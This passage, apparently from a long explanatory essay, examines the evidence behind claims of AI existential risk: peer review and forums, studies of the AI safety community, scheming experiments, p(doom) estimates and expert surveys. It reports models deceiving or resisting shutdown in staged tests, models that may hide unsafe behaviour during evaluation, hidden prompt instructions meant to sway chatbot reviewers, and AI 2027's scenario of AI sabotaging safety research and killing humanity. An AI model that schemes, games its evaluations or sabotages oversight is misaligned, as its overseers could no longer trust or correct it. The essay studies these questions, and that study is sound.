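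Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that the bar should be much lower when people are deciding what to investigate. Wrongly dismissing a grave risk costs far more than wrongly examining a harmless one, so a small probability is enough to justify a serious look. Suppose a precaution costs C, the disaster would cost L, and the precaution would remove a fraction r of the risk. The precaution is worth its cost when the probability p of the disaster satisfies

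p > C ÷ (r × L)

In an invented example, an AI disaster would cost $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output. A $10 million research programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth paying for if the disaster had more than one chance in a million. A ban on advanced AI that cost $10 trillion in lost benefits and removed half of the risk would be worth it only if the probability exceeded 20%. So a listener can think extinction very unlikely, pay for research on it, and still reject the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares demand. Thorstad and Price can both be right, because Thorstad is discussing what to believe and Price is discussing what to examine.

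The loss from extinction would exceed a year's output. As L grows, the required probability falls towards zero, so anybody with a frightening enough story could claim a share of the budget. Yudkowsky himself named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. Price's low bar therefore needs some test of plausibility, such as a mechanism that specialists cannot easily refute. Kraus applies something like this test when he finds the book's case unproven and adds that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

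Price developed his view in a 2015 essay on cold fusion, the claim by two chemists in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories failed to reproduce it, and the subject became disreputable. Price called this a reputation trap. In his account, scientists outside the trap will not examine the evidence for fear of losing their reputations, and nobody listens to those inside because they have already lost theirs. The absence of respectable supporters is therefore little evidence that scientists have considered the claim and rejected it.

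AI researchers who avoided talking about dangerous machines before 2014 may have been in a similar position, and recasting the danger as accidents with cleaning robots let them study part of it without risking their reputations. But cranks also complain that respectable people refuse to look. The phrenologist Combe compared himself to Galileo, although phrenology was wrong. Somebody with a reputation to lose has to examine the evidence. Google eventually spent about $10 million for about 30 researchers to do this for cold fusion, and in 2019 they reported in Nature that they had found no sign of it.

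## Peer review, online forums and experiments as marks of real research

A reader who knows nothing about fusion can still see that Google's researchers reported their result in Nature and not on a personal website. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, specialists normally read it, look for mistakes and advise whether to reject it. Outsiders can treat this peer review as a sign that somebody competent has checked the work. Many researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI do without peer review and post their work on online forums, release it as preprints (papers made public before any review) or publish it as company reports. Critics use the place of publication to judge whether the research is serious.

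How useful peer review is as a mark of sound research depends on how many authors submit their papers. Suppose that reviewers accept 50% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones, and that every author submits. A reader who thinks a paper is as likely to be sound as not should raise that estimate to 83% on learning that a journal accepted it, and lower it to 36% on learning that none did. If authors in another field submit only one paper in five, regardless of quality, acceptance should still raise the estimate to 83%. But the lack of acceptance should lower it only to 48%, which makes it almost no evidence against a paper in that field.

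### Why so much of the work appears elsewhere

AI safety researchers long had few obvious places to submit their work. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) notes that the field had no independent conference at the time, although the larger AI conferences regularly held workshops on it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

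Many safety researchers also think peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Krueger found in 2023 that researchers outside universities tended to give three other reasons for not publishing in the usual venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. None of these reasons depends on whether the work is sound, so the lack of journal papers is weak evidence against it. But researchers who talk only to colleagues may never hear from the people most likely to find their mistakes.

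The forums have their own gatekeepers. Many safety researchers post on LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist community, or on the more selective Alignment Forum. To join the latter, even people who work professionally in alignment must win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Discussion is fast and often detailed, but members tend to know one another and share assumptions, so their approval is not an independent check. Specialists in language processing also complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is computing internally, keep reinventing existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Transformer's main funder is also a major funder of AI safety research, so Transformer has no obvious interest in exaggerating these faults.

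Nearly everyone in machine learning uses preprints, so using them does not set AI safety apart. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments to US federal agencies about AI. Preprints made up 41.9% of the comments' research citations, with no reliable difference between businesses, universities and civil society groups. By the time of the study, 43.5% of the cited preprints had passed peer review. They also cite a finding that preprints rose from 5% of the research cited in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Anyone who ignored work without peer review would therefore ignore much of what regulators read about AI, whichever side it favoured.

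Peer review in computer science is a weaker check than it sounds. According to Transformer, overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to review papers. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice and forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers meant to make a chatbot's review favorable. Open publication has problems too. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports that major machine-learning venues have restricted position papers, which argue for a view, because the quality of submissions was declining.

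Readers of company reports have to allow for papers that were never published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications and commented mostly on how the work would look. A former researcher there said that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These anonymous accounts cannot establish how OpenAI decides what to publish. If they are accurate, though, its papers contain too few warnings, which is the opposite of what critics who call the warnings marketing would expect.

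### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

In spring 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University began studying how people in this parallel system produce knowledge. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describes an epistemic community, a network of people who share values, methods and standards for what counts as knowledge. A seminar notice from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, names Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as Ahmed's collaborators on this and related work.

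For *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which is concerned with humanity's distant future. Ahmed then identified which research, fellowships and institutions funders were supporting, and described what the money produced.

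They concentrated on four sites. The first was online community-building, through forums such as LessWrong and career advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The second was forecasting, in which funders paid professional forecasters to predict, for instance, when a model would reach a given test score. If a model reached it sooner than predicted, some people in the field took this as a reason to spend more on safety. The third was research papers, on subjects including unexpected abilities in larger models, privacy and bias. The fourth was competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million. Organisers increasingly attached these to academic conferences, hoping to bring AI safety into mainstream computer science.

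Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, and that the ways it recruited people and produced knowledge reinforced each other. A student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* might look for a forum on the subject, find career advice there, take a job at an AI company and read the forum's papers in the evenings. Members now work in industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas have influence far beyond the forums. Ahmed asks whether those ideas could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views.

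Ahmed makes a good case that the institutions are connected. But a study that starts with a set of funders and traces what they paid for is likely to find a connected group, and it cannot show how much safety research happens outside that group. Ahmed acknowledges that a growing number of newcomers have no attachment to effective altruism or longtermism, though she argues that they still have to pass through institutions shaped by both. She also describes the feared danger as lying "hundreds of years from now", which makes the concern sound less urgent than it was, since many of the people she studied expected the danger within decades or sooner.

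Readers of Ahmed's article on the blog Crooked Timber disagreed about what mattered. One, who had posted on LessWrong for over a year, broadly accepted her conclusions. Another was more interested in whether anyone could plausibly explain how AI would cause extinction, a question the study was not designed to answer. A third predicted that people from fields such as computer security would soon outnumber longtime members and change the community's character.

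In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Silva did not examine how many of their authors came through the forums and fellowships that Ahmed described. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* still relies on Ahmed's account to describe the culture behind much of today's research and policymaking.

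### What 81 indexed papers can show

Bareis and colleagues read only peer-reviewed work and left out the forums. On September 27, 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for articles that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search returned 233 results. They removed 45 duplicates, screened the remaining 188, kept 110 to read and then dropped another 29, which left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

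They asked how the papers defined AI and connected it with existential risk, how they treated time and probability, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions they discussed. They found that many papers treated AI as humanity's rival and often measured it by contests such as chess and Go. A considerable share also tied the loss of control to consciousness or sentience, usually without evidence that a machine could have either. One paper stipulated that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality".

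Bareis and colleagues found many calculations about timing and probability, which in their view made guesses look precise, and several accounts in which AGI arrives almost without warning. Hardly any paper considered who would supply the chips, money, data and political support that AGI would need. Thorstad was an exception, because he argued that physical limits on chips would slow progress. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the feared futures were "wishful worries", a historian's term for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones, and that policymakers did not need to give them priority.

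Bareis and colleagues left out everything else because an earlier review had found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate, and they assumed that the databases' strict standards would ensure well-argued papers. This was a fair way to judge the subject at its best, since it avoided singling out amateurs. But their findings count against the assumption. If dozens of papers with vague definitions and unsupported claims about consciousness passed peer review, it was not a good test of argument in this field. They come close to saying so when they ask whether the pursuit of citations makes journals vulnerable to sensational claims.

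Their search terms also favoured speculation. Much technical work avoids the subject of human extinction, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did, so a search for "human extinction" will miss it even when a journal publishes it. Some of the most relevant work is also scarce at conferences, where Silva found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva assigned each paper one main topic based on its title and abstract, so the count leaves out researchers who study interpretability because they fear a catastrophe. Still, it suggests that people who study these dangers directly publish mostly in the preprints and company reports that Bareis and colleagues excluded.

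A wider search would probably have overturned their finding that the literature leaves out material conditions. Ahmed observes that leading figures in AI safety have long treated computing power as a strategic resource that governments should monitor, and Yudkowsky and Soares built their proposed ban around the control of chips. Consciousness would probably have been less prominent too, because the accidents that technical researchers study can happen without it. But the forums would have added speculation of their own. Transformer mentions LessWrong's past support for the idea that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. And because no one has observed a superintelligence, any forecast of its behaviour would still have been speculative.

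"Speculative" is therefore a reasonable description of the journal literature as of September 2024. Bareis and colleagues concede that their databases do not cover all scientific views, but they draw a conclusion about the dangers themselves, and a danger is not unlikely just because the arguments for it are weak. Their review appeared in January 2026, after more than a year of further experiments.

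### The gap between safety and ethics

Conference papers also record who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They excluded preprints because nobody had reviewed them and many would have duplicated conference papers. Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers: 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two.

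Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. They could connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author through five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the categories at random.

The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller categorised authors by their papers, so co-authors tend to land in the same category simply because they share a paper. The same method classed 51% of authors as mixed, meaning that their papers used some of both vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled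 the categories at random, so most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with safety and ethics.

Silva found a separation between safety and ethics research without using co-authorship data. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in the sample. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that a discipline's boundaries have stronger effects once journals, conferences and funders are organised around them. Reviewers quietly do boundary-work when they accept or reject papers, because they also decide which harms and which evidence belong to their field.

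Safety and ethics papers rely on different evidence. In Silva's sample, 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% drew on systems in actual use. For ethics papers the figures were 69%, 11% and 5%. Silva's main complaint is that safety researchers count harm to Black people as bias and not as a safety problem, and no abstract among the safety papers named a Black community. Part of this comes from Silva's definitions, which put most research on social bias under ethics. As a check, Silva looked at how papers about race described the harm, whatever their category, and found safety terms in only 3 of 254.

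In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Participants from every background agreed that research with human subjects was valuable, but those with technical backgrounds tended to value it less. One participant complained of an obsession with single scores, such as a scale from 0 to 100 that was "totally arbitrary". Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so the disagreement may be wider among other researchers.

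### Experiments on existing models

A computer scientist who would refuse to review an essay about human extinction can still review an experiment. Typically, researchers give an existing model a goal and an invented situation where it could reach that goal more easily by deceiving someone or breaking a rule. They run the test many times, change one detail and count how often the model misbehaves. A reviewer can ask about the number of runs or the wording of the instructions, as with any other experiment.

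*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study presented in 2026, identifies four devices that make speculative risks tangible in such experiments: behavioural signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. A false statement in a model's records can serve as the signature of a hidden tendency to deceive. A simulated office can be a microcosm of a world in which AI has real responsibilities. A single case of a model resisting shutdown would be an existence proof, because it would show that such resistance is possible. In a stress test, researchers push a model until it fails.

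Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) attributes an earlier version of the study to the sociologists Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser. They examined 168 job advertisements from 80,000 Hours and found that employers wanted people with both academic rigour and a talent for industrial innovation, who could think independently and work in a team. They concluded that AI safety is a space between fields, not a young profession still taking shape. They call it a "trading zone", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments can cooperate without agreeing on exactly what they are doing. The 2026 study adds that researchers with mixed credentials hold these institutions together, and that AI safety's ambiguities are useful to it and should not be mistaken for immaturity or deception.

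People who disagree about the larger danger from AI can use the same experimental result. An engineer can treat it as a fault to fix, an academic can publish it and an official can cite it. This helps to explain how experiments gave the study of AI risk scientific standing, but it does not show whether they are good evidence of the larger danger.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, doubt that many experiments on AI scheming are rigorous. Scheming is when a model secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers attributed human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues see a risk of the same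 mistakes in AI. A model that writes "I must hide this" may be pursuing a goal, or it may be continuing a story that the researchers began. In a passage quoted in *Transformer*, they warn that people who already fear AI may be "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". They want researchers to continue the work with more rigour.

Even when a staged test finds a real effect, it may reveal little about how often the behaviour happens elsewhere. The rate in ordinary use is roughly the chance that a similar situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model misbehaves in it. For example, if a hypothetical model cheated in 40% of staged runs, but only one real task in a million resembled the test, it would cheat in this way on 0.4 tasks per million. That rate is low, but it would still produce 400 cases a day if people gave the model a billion tasks a day. The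 experiment measures only the 40%, so finding out how often similar situations arise requires studying real use.

Staged tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so passing a test does not prove that it is safe. The objection about staging applies only partly to the intrusions of July 2026. They reached real organisations' computers, but they began in tests and do not show how models behave in everyday use.

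A good experiment can also come with a bad conclusion. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* discusses a study that used models' errors on harder tasks to predict that future AI would cause accidents more often than it would consistently pursue a wrong goal. The article accepts the observations but denies that they support the study's advice to concentrate on accidents, and argues that peer review in machine learning is not designed to catch this kind of error. Reviewers know how to check the measurements, but the advice depends on how people will use future systems and how much harm each kind of failure would do. The doubtful conclusion in this case was fairly reassuring, so the problem is not limited to people who warn of disaster.

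Having other researchers repeat an experiment is a better test of its result than looking at which journal published it. Navaie looked for outside checks of this kind in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

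## Surveys, probabilities and the authority of numbers

Nearly all readers can understand a percentage, but few will find out whether anyone has repeated an experiment on AI scheming. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) puts Evan Hubinger's estimate first and Jacob Coxon's parting words, which had prompted it, after a dash. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Estimates of this kind, informally called p(doom), vary enormously even among people who know the technology well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun,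 who thinks the chance is effectively zero.

### Why a figure seems impartial

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that modern societies rely so heavily on figures because quantification is a "technology of distance". A banker who has known a farmer for 20 years can lend on the strength of that acquaintance, but a distant ministry needs figures for acreage, yields and debts, which clerks record according to fixed rules. These figures let strangers deal with each other without knowing each other's character. They seem impartial because the rules leave clerks little room for favouritism.

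Porter also argued that experts turn to strict calculation when their authority is weak. British actuaries in the 1850s had enough standing to tell a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams against railways, power companies and rival agencies, and developed increasingly detailed rules for weighing costs against benefits.

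Bareis and colleagues apply Porter's idea to the probabilities in the papers they reviewed. In one, the author gave a 5% chance of AGI within a few years. In another, by their account, the authors estimated that agents built from language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make the people who state them look like experts on the future. They argue that the figures also imply that somebody should act, since a measure that cuts a risk by a stated percentage sounds worth taking. They did not test this interpretation on readers.

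The figures Porter describes were impartial because clerks followed the same rules to produce them, so any two clerks should record the same acreage. Yampolskiy and LeCun have no such rules for turning what they know about AI into a percentage, so a p(doom) is a personal judgement, even though it looks like a measurement.

Putting the same judgement into words can hide disagreement and make the claim hard to test. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the sentence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control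 in the very near term". He could mean 2% or 40%, and almost no outcome could show that he was wrong.

Someone who states a number is easier to correct. If a person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and later gives 5% by 2100, readers can tell that the estimate has fallen, which they couldn't if the person had said "real risk" both times. Other people can also use the number to work out whether a precaution is worthwhile. None of this shows whether the number is right. Hubinger and Nanda gave only lower limits, and "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%.

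### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey of thousands of researchers has some of the rules that a single p(doom) estimate lacks: a list of people to contact, fixed wording and a method of combining the answers. These rules make the survey a measurement of what researchers believe, but it may still be a poor measurement of the danger.

For the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. They offered payment and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part, or 2,778 people, and 95% of those finished. Everyone who finished had answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, one that was the same for all and one chosen at random from three variants.

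| What the researchers had to estimate | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming somebody builds them | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

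The median, or middle answer, was twice as high for extinction caused by losing control of AI as for extinction caused by AI advances in general. The two medians cannot both be right if they describe the same people's beliefs, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But the answers differed less than the medians suggest, because people tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The share answering at least 10% was 47% for AI advances in general and 51% for losing control, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

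*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer to the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some researchers gave very high answers. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, the average for "extremely bad" was only 9%. One would expect it to be higher than 16.2%, if anything, since the question also covered other terrible outcomes and respondents had to assume that the machines exist. Having to leave room for good outcomes probably lowered the average.

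Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ*, a reply to critics, that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, because the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their comments.

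### Two dates for nearly the same event

The wording mattered even more when Grace and colleagues asked about timelines. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about occupations instead of tasks, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, but the second date was 69 years later.

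Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a specific job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

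A subtler change in the question also had a large effect. Some people received a probability, such as 50%, and gave the number of years, while others received a number of years and gave the probability. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than any one of these dates, because the wording stayed nearly the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues invited authors from only two venues in 2022, but in 2023 authors from those venues gave answers similar to everyone else's. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, and its October 2025 FAQ said the results would appear "soon".

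### Who did not answer

Critics of the AI Impacts survey objected to its choice of participants as well as its questions. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

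More generally, people who fear AI may have been keener to answer. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or more replied at a rate of 20%, and everyone else at 12%, the overall rate would still be 15% and half of the replies would still be 5% or more. But the true share of researchers holding that view would be about 38%. Bias of this kind could therefore change the result a good deal, but it could not account for all of it. Even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 5%, about 7% of the whole list would still have put the risk at 5% or more.

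AI Impacts checked whether enthusiasts had skewed the result by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines more intelligent than humans. Their median answer was also 5%, so it is unlikely that committed believers produced the figure. The check doesn't detect sceptics who refused to take part, as Thomas Dietterich did. It also relies on people who have barely considered the question and may not have much of an opinion to measure.

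AI Impacts replies that the survey is valuable even if its forecasts are unreliable. People had often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true, but the answers show that some do. The survey supports that modest conclusion well, whatever the true probability of extinction is.

### What worries researchers most

In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers with an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did so partly because they disliked surveys that ask for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for probabilities treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

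O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people with papers in a large preprint archive to take their survey, without payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. They give the response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the responses analysed. The 15% response rate that AI Impacts reports for its own survey counts anyone who answered at least one question, so the fair comparison is with 7.6%.

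O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers to the open question by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk had 3.4%. They call this a corrective to the attention given to speculative dangers in AI safety, and conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

The ranking depends partly on how the answers are grouped. "Alignment and control" had 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Combined with existential risk, they would make up as much as 10.4% of answers, almost level with malicious use. That total would overstate concern about extinction, because a person can worry about controlling AI without fearing extinction, and some answers received more than one code. But using one broad category instead of four narrow ones would move the subject from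 outside the top ten to near the top of the list. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

### How both results can be true

Asking people to name only their greatest worry also makes every worry look rare. The same researchers chose from a list of possible harms, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation. Only 8.8% named it as their greatest worry. The 8.8% is not evidence that AI researchers are relaxed about misinformation, and the 3.4% for existential risk has the same limitation.

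A researcher might think AI will almost certainly flood the internet with lies and has a 5% chance of ending civilisation. If asked for one worry, she may well name the lies, because she can already see them, but she will still write 5% if asked for a probability of extinction. If half of all researchers thought like her, the London team could report that hardly anyone puts extinction first, while AI Impacts could report that half give it a chance of 5% or more.

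The spread of false information was the top concern in both surveys. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% of respondents said this one deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario.

Headlines emphasized different parts of the survey results. Scientific American describes the news stories of January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. That claim presents a very wide range of answers as a single belief shared by the whole profession. Karanam's article was titled "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not", but people can be concerned about a threat without ranking it first.

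Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of respondents said to a large extent or almost entirely. An editor could have used the reassuring headline "Most AI researchers blame fears on misunderstanding", which would have been as accurate as the alarming headlines about 5%.

### Do the worried know more?

Field ran a much smaller survey to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected something more like an agent that might resist. The tool group knew less about the concepts of AI safety, and the least worried people were the least familiar with them. Even so, 77% of all respondents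 agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field states in his summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of it. His detailed results imply that at least 37% had, since the other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard the name.

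Field thinks much of the disagreement arises because many experts dismiss the danger without having encountered the arguments for it, and he recommends that advocates start by explaining the basic concepts. His respondents rated their knowledge of machine learning far above their knowledge of AI safety, so expertise in building AI evidently does not guarantee familiarity with those arguments.

The cause could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible may then read about it and learn the vocabulary. People who can define "ascendant" and "trine" are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Field's recruitment makes this harder to rule out. About ten of his respondents were safety researchers, and he found most of them through a Cambridge fellowship he was part of. Their average agreement that people overstate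 catastrophic risks was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. This group alone, with its strong views and familiarity with the terms, could produce much of the correlation.

An experiment could help separate the two explanations. If ignorance is the cause, giving the arguments to randomly chosen sceptics should make them more worried. Field randomly assigned his respondents to read one of four short passages, but fewer than 30 people read each one, too few to detect anything but a large change. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought more about AI's risks also gave higher probabilities of disaster, which fits both explanations equally well. So the correlation is a good reason to ask a sceptical expert which arguments he has considered, but not to assume that he would change his mind.

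### Reading a claim that experts agree

The choice of respondents can affect a survey's result more than anything else, so readers need to know how they were chosen. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of about 50% before the event, compared with 5% among the researchers. The question was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who are already worried go to such events.

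The exact question matters just as much. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted, particularly after the incidents of summer 2026, but the 2023 survey asked respondents which speed would make them most optimistic for humanity. A person could prefer the current speed on that question and still support slowing the most advanced systems.

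Even a careful organisation can misreport what its own survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of scientists, economists and skilled forecasters that answers questions about AI every month. In 2025 the institute reported that the panel's average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In fact, it had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

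Summarising a survey means choosing a few words or a single figure to represent all the answers, and press reports have made mistakes in doing so. TIME wrote in its profile of Katja Grace, the lead researcher on the AI Impacts surveys, that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research. In her survey, 70% thought society should prioritise it more than it does. IFLScience called the 5% figure the mean, but it was the median, and the mean was 16.2%. It also repeated a line from the survey paper saying that as many as 51% of researchers gave a "greater than" 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The median for that question was exactly 10%, which would be impossible if more than half had answered above it. The correct wording, which Grace and colleagues use in their abstract, is "at least" 10%.

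## Dated forecasts, revisions and track records

The survey date of 2047 for machines that can do every task came from many researchers, so no individual will look foolish if it is wrong. A forecaster who gives a year under their own name gets more attention, because a year makes a good headline and tells readers how long they have, but opponents can declare the forecast wrong once that year has passed. Anthropic took this risk when it predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%, but gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. The post also says that a more precise forecast with some earlier milestones would have been better, because outsiders could have judged it before its deadline.

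### "AI 2027" as a model, a story and a prophecy

The best-known dated forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters published on April 3, 2025. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI takes over the company's coding, then its research, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. China steals one of the company's models, which makes the race between the two countries closer. When employees find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and humanity survives, with some luck.

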